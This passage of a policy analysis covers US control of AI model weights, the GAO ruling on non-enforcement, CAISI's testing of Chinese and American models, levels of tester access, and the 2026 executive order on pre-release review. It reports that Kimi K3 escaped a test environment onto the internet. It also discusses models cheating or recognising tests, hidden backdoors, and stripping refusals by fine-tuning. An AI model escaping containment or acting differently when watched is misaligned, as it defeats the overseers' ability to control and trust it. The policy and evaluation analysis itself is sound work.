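BIS justified the rule by arguing that someone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards more easily than a remote user can, and can keep using the model indefinitely. US intelligence and homeland security officials had warned that AI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, and the intelligence assessment also mentioned cyberattacks. But American developers sometimes needed to store their models abroad to give foreign customers good service. A licence would let them do so under conditions and give the government time to study each generation of models before the weights spread.

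This argument is strongest for transfers that a developer makes knowingly, such as copying weights to a partner's data centre, because someone stealing weights would not apply for a licence. The rule could reduce theft by setting security conditions and limiting the number of places where weights were stored, but it added little protection for weights kept in the United States. BIS believed that developers were already closely guarding the weights of the most advanced closed models, so few companies may have wanted to make the transfers it was most worried about.

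The Trump administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to Steptoe. ClickOnDetroit's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that the administration was responding to complaints from the technology industry and foreign governments. The article describes the rule as a limit on chip exports and does not mention weights.

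The diplomatic objection concerned the list of favoured places, which included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. A company in Poland, Austria or Portugal would have faced a presumption of denial for weights that a company in Spain could receive without a licence. BIS answered that the listed governments had taken measures to prevent diversion, and that the rule let companies everywhere use the models remotely.

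Concerns about cost and innovation applied less to the weight control than to the chip control, at least at first, because the weight control covered only closed models above a very high threshold and did not affect ordinary customers. Its burden could have grown as more developers passed 10^26, particularly if the government was slow to publish the guidance they needed to classify their models. BIS received 67 public comments on the whole rule, according to the docket record (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

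### Commerce stops enforcement

On 13 May 2025, Commerce announced in a press release that it would repeal and replace the rule. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told staff not to enforce it in the meantime.

The same day, BIS issued a policy statement on chips and other goods used to train AI models. It emphasised BIS's existing controls on end uses and end users. The administration was therefore giving up the general licence requirement for weights but keeping its power to intervene in particular cases.

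Commerce published two versions of the press release. The web page said that Commerce had "announced" the rule's rescission, while the PDF, dated a day earlier, said that it had "initiated" it. Repealing the rule required a new regulation, which Commerce had not published by early 2026. It told GAO that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rescission process was complete.

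A company that sent controlled weights to India without a licence during this period would have broken a requirement still legally in force. It would have been relying on Commerce's announcement that its staff would not enforce that requirement.

### The GAO decision

On 19 November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked GAO whether the announcement fell under the Congressional Review Act. This law requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject the rule.

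GAO answered on 12 May 2026 with decision B-337935, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*. GAO found that the planned repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule was not yet final, so there was nothing for Congress to review. But the policy of not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule was already a rule in the legal sense, and Commerce should have sent that policy to Congress before putting it into effect. The AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

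To reach this conclusion, GAO applied the definition of a rule in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make regulations. The press release was an agency statement, applied to every company covered by the AI Diffusion Rule, and set policy for the future.

Commerce objected that the press release was only the first step towards a repeal. It cited a court test under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO replied that courts use this test to decide when someone can sue an agency, whereas the Congressional Review Act concerns oversight by Congress. In any case, GAO saw nothing provisional about the instruction to staff, since Commerce had not asked for comments on it or described any procedure that might change it.

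Commerce also argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion over enforcement. The Act exempts rules about an agency's own procedures if they don't substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. In a 2024 decision, for example, GAO had applied this exemption to an Education Department announcement that for 12 months it would not treat student loan borrowers who missed payments as being in default. The payments were still due and interest kept building up, so GAO found that the borrowers' obligations had not changed.

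GAO considered the Commerce announcement closer to a case it had decided in January 2026. In that case, the credit union regulator had told some credit unions that they no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees, and GAO found that this changed their obligations. Commerce had likewise set aside licensing and reporting duties for everyone, with no date for restoring them. It had also told GAO that not enforcing them would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

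The decision is most open to dispute in its comparison with student loans. The licence requirement for weights also remained in the law, so Commerce could argue that it had changed only its enforcement. GAO replied that the requirement no longer had any practical effect. The student-loan measure delayed penalties for a fixed period, while Commerce was acting as if the AI Diffusion Rule were already gone.

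On 18 May, Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS had not sent the press release to Congress or indicated whether it would. The weight control stayed in the regulations, unenforced, pending a formal repeal.

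## Government testing and the kinds of model access it needs

While Commerce was not enforcing the licence requirement for weights, it continued to test models by agreement with their developers. It renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. In its published work of 2026, CAISI tested closed American models through an API and ran downloaded Chinese models on its own servers. A tester with the weights can do things that an API rarely allows, such as retraining the model, but each extra copy of a closed model's weights increases the risk of theft.

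### CAISI's mandate

When the US Department of Commerce announced the new name, CAISI, Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". CAISI was to be industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, and to look for vulnerabilities and threats in American and foreign systems.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre further tasks. One was to work with American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). By September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both described security improvements they made after tests by CAISI and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). Another task was to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party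 talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes this instruction.

By late October 2026 the centre had been renamed again, and its NIST web page is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page uses the term "SI systems" where earlier documents used "AI". The centre still depends on voluntary agreements. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and focuses on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also checks foreign systems for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. An executive order of June 2026 gave classified testing of cyber capabilities to other agencies.

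According to Khanna, the administration removed Collin Burns as the centre's director in April 2026 after four days in the job. Chris Fall resigned from the post in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily.

### The agreements with developers

Five developers are publicly known to have testing agreements with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta.

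CAISI can evaluate these companies' models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and a group of government experts called the TRAINS Taskforce regularly gives feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

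NIST's announcement does not mention weights, and neither does Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), which describes joint work on test methods, datasets and ways to probe for misuse and unexpected behaviour. The omission matters because of the provision for classified testing. Testers on a classified network normally can't send questions to a model on the public internet, so someone has to install a copy inside the network. The developer, a cloud company or the government could control that copy. The announcements do not specify who would guard the weights, who could access them or when the holder would have to delete them.

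Commerce later removed the May announcement from its website without explanation. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*, which relied on a Reuters report, the link first led to an error message and then to CAISI's home page. The article reported no sign that testing had stopped. It also reported that several federal officials had questioned whether the government should get access to models before release, because foreign spies might target that access.

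### The limits on publication

On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd cites the article as his source for this news in a letter to two White House officials (Budd 2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the *Journal*'s account, says administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the new executive order. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources. It named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction, and said CAISI would probably continue evaluating models internally.

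Budd asked the officials to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre had warned American businesses through its reports about security flaws in Chinese models.

The pause in work on Chinese models was short. NIST (2026) released an assessment of one on 17 July, and a joint assessment with AISI of another followed six days later. In mid-August, Khanna was still asking Commerce to justify blocking CAISI's reports. He also objected that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on censorship, and the July assessments contain no such findings. By December, NIST was again listing new guidance from the centre, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

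The public can see much less of what CAISI finds in American models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports on some of their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. These reports may understate CAISI's contribution, since developers do not have to publish everything government testers tell them, and some of it may be classified.

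### What testers can do with each kind of access

Commercial models have two layers of protection. *Model-level safeguards* are behaviors the developer trained into the weights, such as refusing certain requests. *System-level safeguards* are separate programs that check questions and answers and can block them. A developer can switch off system-level safeguards for a tester without changing the model.

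A tester with access to the public version of a model can find out what an ordinary customer could get from it and whether its safeguards withstand known jailbreaks. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI, needs little more than the ability to ask questions and read the answers. Scale tried it on roughly 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached 67%. They usually answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use.

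When a model refuses a question, testers learn little about its abilities, because it may still be able to answer. Testing through public access adds almost no risk that the model's weights will be stolen. But the questions pass through the developer's computers, and if a model is later trained on them, its score will overstate its abilities. Scale keeps DualChem's questions private for this reason.

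A version without safeguards gives a better measure of what a model can do, such as whether it could break into a company's network. The results can still be too low, because the model's training may make it refuse even with the filters off, or because the tester may not have found the best way to prompt it. To learn whether customers could get the same help, the tester has to use the public version. The main security risk is that someone could steal the tester's login and use the unfiltered model. The developer can watch for this and close the account, and the weights stay with the developer.

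Fine-tuning access lets a tester train the model further and then test the altered copy. This can show how easily someone could train away the refusals, or how much a model would gain from specialised data. It also helps show whether a model lacks a skill or has it but doesn't display it. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks, then 60% of a fresh set after the tester trains it on a few hundred solved examples. It probably had much of the skill already, because that is a small number of examples to learn it from. A failure to improve is weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, because an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed.

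The developer can run the training on its own machines, so the tester never receives the weights. But the training may produce a model more dangerous than the original, and somebody has to guard that model and then delete it. The developer would also normally see the training data, which is a problem if the data concern weapons.

Testers can learn more about how a model reaches its answers by examining its reasoning and activations. The *reasoning* is text that many models write before they answer. Developers often show customers only a summary of it, but the full text may reveal that a model cheated on a task or identified it as a test. *Activations* are the intermediate results of the model's arithmetic. A tester could compare them when the model takes a conversation to be a test and when it takes one to be with a real customer, and look for differences that its answers do not show.

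Neither a model's reasoning nor its activations provide a complete record of why it did something. The reasoning can omit influences on the answer, and researchers can interpret only part of what the activations contain. Both also reveal more about the model than its answers do. A competitor could use the full reasoning for distillation, for example, so the developer has to limit how much of it to share.

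With the full weights, a tester can run all of these experiments without the developer's help. The tester can work offline with secret questions, change the model freely and keep an exact copy to compare with later versions. They can also check that two copies are identical by comparing a short fingerprint computed from each file. With only API access, the tester has to trust that the developer is serving the model it plans to release.

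The weights don't include the developer's filters or account monitoring, so a tester still needs access to the public service to judge those. A tester also can't read the weights like a program's code to find every hidden behaviour. If the weights were stolen, the theft couldn't be undone.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones.

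To compare models across benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models and put them on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by about ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

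A single score for ability hides differences between fields. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 scored within a few points of each other in mathematics, but on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were private, so DeepSeek had less chance to prepare for them.

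CAISI next evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its general abilities were similar to those of an American model from December 2025, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of one from February 2026. The interval between closed models and open models of similar ability, which NTIA had called the "policymaking runway", was therefore about four months in cyber.

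The table gives CAISI's scores, in percent, for the two Chinese models and three closed American ones. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing attacks from known software flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Computer security puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated from a sample) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
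| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

CAISI downloaded the weights of both Chinese models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not use the companies' APIs or those of other hosts, and warned that tests through those services might give different results. For GLM-5.2, it used a quantized (less precise) version, which Z.ai appears to serve to customers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that quantization and CAISI's settings had not made the model noticeably worse.

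CAISI controlled the test by running the models itself, but it did not use the weights to alter the models, and all of them kept their model-level safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when it worked as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

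CAISI described these safeguard results as a lower bound on the ease of misuse, because anyone who hosts an open model can remove its refusals. CAISI had everything it needed to measure how much removing them would change the results, but the published report does not include that measurement. It is arguably the most important measurement for an open-weight model, since a serious attacker would not be limited to clever prompts.

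### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were public

CAISI and AISI had less freedom with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI had evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

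Because of the way K3 was hosted, the evaluators ran only some of their cyber tests. They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the result is less certain than for other models. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than in CAISI's own report. K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

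The institutes also used a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network in which a model tries to carry out a complete attack. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The range had no active defenders and deliberately included a route for the attacker, so the result applies to small, poorly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

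A government that learns of a dangerous ability before the weights are public may still be able to warn people who run vulnerable networks. But testers who can use only the hosted model cannot try the modifications that anyone will be able to make when the weights are released a few days later. AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro after Moonshot released the weights.

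### Testing closed American models

For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models through cloud-based APIs. It had access to versions without system-level safeguards, which it used to measure capabilities, and it tested safeguards on the configuration that the public gets.

CAISI therefore depended on the American companies for unfiltered versions of their models, which OpenAI or Anthropic could withdraw. It did not depend on the Chinese companies in this way, and it can keep the GLM-5.2 weights for as long as it likes. CAISI could still compare capabilities directly, because it questioned all the models in much the same way and did not remove the refusals trained into their weights.

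In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI also disabled the system-level safeguards of the closed American models they tested. The best of these models averaged 28.5 of the cyber range's 32 steps. In earlier tests, four closed models that were already publicly available had completed the whole attack, the most capable of them in six or seven of ten attempts.

If the filters had been on, the models might have refused the task at the start, and the two institutes would have learned little about the models' skill. The scores therefore do not show how far a paying customer could get with the filters on. The range also did not penalize actions that would set off security alerts, so the same attack on a real company would probably be harder.

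### Whether the government should hold the weights

The case for giving testers the weights is strongest when the tests are secret. The government may not want a developer to see questions based on classified knowledge of nuclear weapons or of flaws in military networks. If the model runs on a government machine, the questions stay on that machine. The testers also don't need permission for each experiment, and the developer cannot recognise their traffic and treat it differently from a customer's.

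Access to the weights also helps testers when the developer plans to publish them. Attackers will be able to fine-tune the published model, so testers should try this first. Sharing the weights with testers adds little security risk because they will soon be public anyway, although an early theft would still matter if the tests led the developer to cancel the release.

An extra copy of the weights is a much greater risk when the model is closed. A copy in a government building would attract foreign intelligence services, a concern officials have raised about access before release. There might be several copies if each agency that takes part in testing wants its own. A foreign service could bribe or threaten any administrator or researcher who can open the file, and a careless one could expose it by accident. CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026, and that turnover makes it poorly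 suited to guard a file that may stay dangerous for years.

Testers who run a model themselves also have to contain it. Khanna's letter cites reports that Kimi K3 got out of a test environment and onto the open internet during third-party testing in August 2026. A developer can also fail to contain a model, but it usually knows its model better than an outside tester does. Running a frontier model also takes scarce chips and skilled staff. CAISI had to check its installation of GLM-5.2 against published scores, which an unreleased model may not have.

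CAISI's published record gives little support for a general demand for weights. CAISI measured the capabilities of closed models through an API, and it ran much the same tests when it had the weights. The benefit of having the weights would come from fine-tuning, studying activations and asking classified questions. A developer could allow fine-tuning and the study of activations on its own machines, so only classified questions give the government a strong reason to run the model where the developer cannot watch.

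### On-site testing and secure enclaves

Government testers could work at the developer's premises, on a computer that holds the weights and has no outside connection. They could fine-tune the model, examine its activations, and leave with only their results. The developer would not have to send the weights anywhere. The developer could also search the testers' equipment and record what they do, which is a drawback if the tests are secret.

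A *secure enclave* is meant to protect both parties. It is a part of a computer whose hardware keeps the data in its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. The hardware also produces a signed record of the software that is running inside. A test could then go as follows:

1. The developer and the testers inspect the test program and agree on what it may send out.
2. The enclave proves to both that it is running this program and no other.
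3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the testers send in their encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test, releases the agreed results and deletes the rest.

A program written to steal the weights could hide pieces of them in the agreed results. Limiting the size of the results makes this much slower. If an enclave holding a two-terabyte model released at most one megabyte a day, copying the weights would take two million days, or almost 5,500 years. The limit does far less to protect the secrets in the weights. A single page of results could reveal how to build a weapon, so someone would still have to read the output before it left the enclave.

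Enclaves have other weaknesses. Their hardware can contain flaws, a large model has to run across many protected chips at once, and the agreed program limits testers' ability to change their plans when they see something odd. Outside researchers would also struggle to tell if a developer had supplied a weaker model than the one it meant to release, unless they could later compare the two files' fingerprints.

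CAISI has begun to study methods of this kind. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on data its owners do not want to share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous testing when the model, data or benchmark has to stay confidential, for reasons that include intellectual property and national security. The announcement names no frontier developer that has agreed to use the methods.

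## The June 2026 executive order on review before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for several agencies to review AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with selected partners. Commerce, whose testing centre already had agreements with five developers, got only a consulting role. The order does not mention model weights or define "access".

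### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit *zero-day* vulnerabilities, or previously undiscovered flaws, in all the main operating systems and web browsers. In one experiment, the Anthropic researchers had models try to write working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since fixed. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

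Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to find software flaws. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers' general-purpose models were likely to gain it too. Over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Anthropic limited the release so that defenders could start fixing important systems before similar models became widely available. The executive order later adopted the same idea.

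Britain's AI Security Institute broadly confirmed the advance. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. The model was also the first to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated network without active defenders, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

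That same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Financial institutions had warned that advanced models could expose critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reports that these warnings led Bessent to become more involved in AI policy. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber caused similar alarm, according to Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026).

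On 6 May, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying a process that would release models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market, but neither the draft order nor the signed one gave any agency that power over models.

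### The draft Trump declined to sign

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives present. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters he didn't like parts of the order and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

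Since the previous evening, Trump had spoken with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a review would slow them down, and that a voluntary system could become mandatory. A technology industry source questioned Treasury's expertise in software flaws and asked whether the arrangement would stop companies from sharing models with allied governments for testing.

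White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because models were becoming more powerful. Trump approved a revised text on the evening of 1 June and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

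The draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full, differs from the signed order in two notable ways:

- The draft allowed government access for up to 90 days. The signed order allows 30, though some in industry had wanted 14.
- The draft had the lead agencies consult the director of NIST. The signed order has them consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST.

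Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credited Sacks with securing a voluntary framework while others pushed for a mandatory one. The leaked draft was already voluntary and contained the same clause against mandatory licensing, so the source may be describing the debate inside the administration rather than a change to the draft. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who works at the lobbying firm BGR, concluded in the firm's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that Sacks had delayed the order only to see Trump sign "practically the same document".

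### Section 3, clause by clause

The review provisions are in section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It puts three officials in charge: the Treasury secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), acting through the NSA director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the process. They had to consult Commerce, the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), and the president's science and technology adviser. The order does not mention CAISI or BIS.

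Section 3(a) requires these officials to develop a classified method for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War. Commerce is not on this second list. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets only the threshold or also decides which models meet it.

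Under the earlier rules, a developer could calculate whether its model had passed the 10^26 threshold. The new benchmark is classified, so the developer will probably have to ask the government, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models to the test and keeps attackers from learning which abilities worry the government most, but it prevents outside experts from checking whether the threshold is sensible. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that foreign developers may hesitate to submit models to an American signals intelligence agency.

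Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. The section does not let the government demand a model that a developer has not offered.

Second, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", so a developer could offer just a week. The order does not define trusted partners, though the word "other" suggests that the government counts as one. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come much earlier than the public release. News reports often describe the window as the 30 days before public release instead.

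This access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, including limits on use and disclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with permission to use the model will leak or steal it. Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the terms before taking part, because the details still had to be negotiated. Under section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need a contract or another law to sue the government.

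Third, developers and the government would choose the trusted partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might receive help from covered models. A company that gets a better model early also gains an advantage over its competitors. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the users of Mythos Preview on its own, and it announced another 150 organisations on the day Trump signed the order.

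Under section 3(c), agencies cannot use section 3 as the basis for requiring a licence, preclearance or permit to develop, publish, release or distribute a model. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers they hold under other laws. BIS could therefore still require an export licence under ECRA, as it did for two Anthropic models ten days later.

### What the order leaves out

The order does not define access, so a developer could comply by giving the NSA an API login, a version of the model without safeguards, or a copy of the weights to run on a classified network. The order refers to cybersecurity in general terms that would apply to such a copy, but it does not set a security standard for the copy, name the agency that would hold it, or require anyone to delete it after the tests. The order left these details to the framework, which the administration finalised in August but had not published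 by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice produce a dangerous virus, but was poor at hacking, would not be a covered frontier model. The 2023 executive order included biological, chemical and nuclear weapons in its definition. CAISI can still test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but section 3 does not provide for access to a model on those grounds.

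The 30-day access period also depends on a plan to release the model, so it never starts if the developer doesn't plan to share the model with partners. The developer may still use a new model internally for months, for example to write software or to help train its successor. During that time, someone could steal the weights, or the model could cause harm inside the company's own systems.

The signed order also does not specify what happens if the tests go badly. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported before the planned signing that the draft would put off this question. Officials could ask the developer to delay the release or fix the problem, but section 3 gives them no way to require either.

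### A timeline for an imaginary model

Suppose a developer finishes training a model that is very good at finding software flaws and decides to take part in the review. The dates below are invented.

| Day | Event | What section 3 provides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training ends, and the developer's staff start using the model | Nothing on internal use |
| 20 | The developer asks whether the model is covered | Covered by 3(b), at the developer's choice |
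| 35 | The NSA decides that the model passes the threshold | Covered by 3(a), with no deadline for an answer |
| 40 | The developer and officials agree on the terms of access and choose partners | Covered by 3(b) |
| 45 | Government testers get access | Covered by 3(b), for up to 30 days before release to partners |
| 75 | Selected banks, utilities and software companies get access | Covered by 3(b), with no minimum or maximum period |
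| 135 | The developer releases the model to the public | No approval needed |
| 200 | The developer releases an updated version | No rule on whether the update needs a new review |

Here the government gets the model 90 days before the public does, even though the access period is only 30 days. But the developer's staff have been using it for 45 days when the testers start. If the May draft had applied and the developer had offered the full 90 days, the partners would have received the model on day 135 and the public, after the same 60-day interval, on day 195.

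The order is less clear about a developer that skips the partner stage and releases its model straight to the public. Developers may be expected to give every covered model to partners first, but the order does not require this.

Anthropic gave the first outside users access to Mythos Preview when it announced the model on 7 April. It would have had to give the government access by 8 March to allow a full 30 days before then, and to ask the NSA for a decision even earlier.

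### The companion memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump signed the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It deals more directly than the order with protecting models from theft. The defence, energy and intelligence officials it names had 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI technologies, including against "malicious distillation attacks". The government could help by sharing intelligence on threats, vetting staff, running joint red-team exercises and improving the security of data centres.

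These measures could protect weights, although the memorandum does not use the word "weights". They could also start before a developer plans a release, unlike the access period in the order. The memorandum separately calls for baseline security practices and standard test methods for AI in national security agencies. It is not addressed to the Commerce secretary.

### Arguments over a voluntary review

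The White House defended the voluntary design by saying that oversight of all new models would harm free speech and innovation. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the statement and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. A voluntary process also needed no new law and built on tests that the main developers already allowed.

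Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law scholars, had defended the May draft on different grounds. They argued that without a settled process, officials would still get access to models, but through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They also argued that a government without such a process would probably improvise and overreach after a serious AI-enabled attack. They acknowledged that a participating developer would release its model later than a competitor that refused. They also doubted whether CAISI had enough staff and resources, since developers had recently released six models within three months.

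Some critics feared the review would not stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray warned that once most large developers take part, those that refuse may face informal pressure and damage to their reputation. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) already advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the order was a step in the right direction but objected to the NSA director's wide discretion. He worried that the government could use that discretion against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. This concern is harder to dismiss because the threshold is classified, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the NSA was treating companies alike.

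Others wanted a stricter system. Before the cancelled signing, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative figures had urged the president to require tests of the most advanced models. In its July assessment, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, listed ways the voluntary approach could fall short. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The assessment did not recommend either approach, but it suggested that Congress consider whether to require testing before release.

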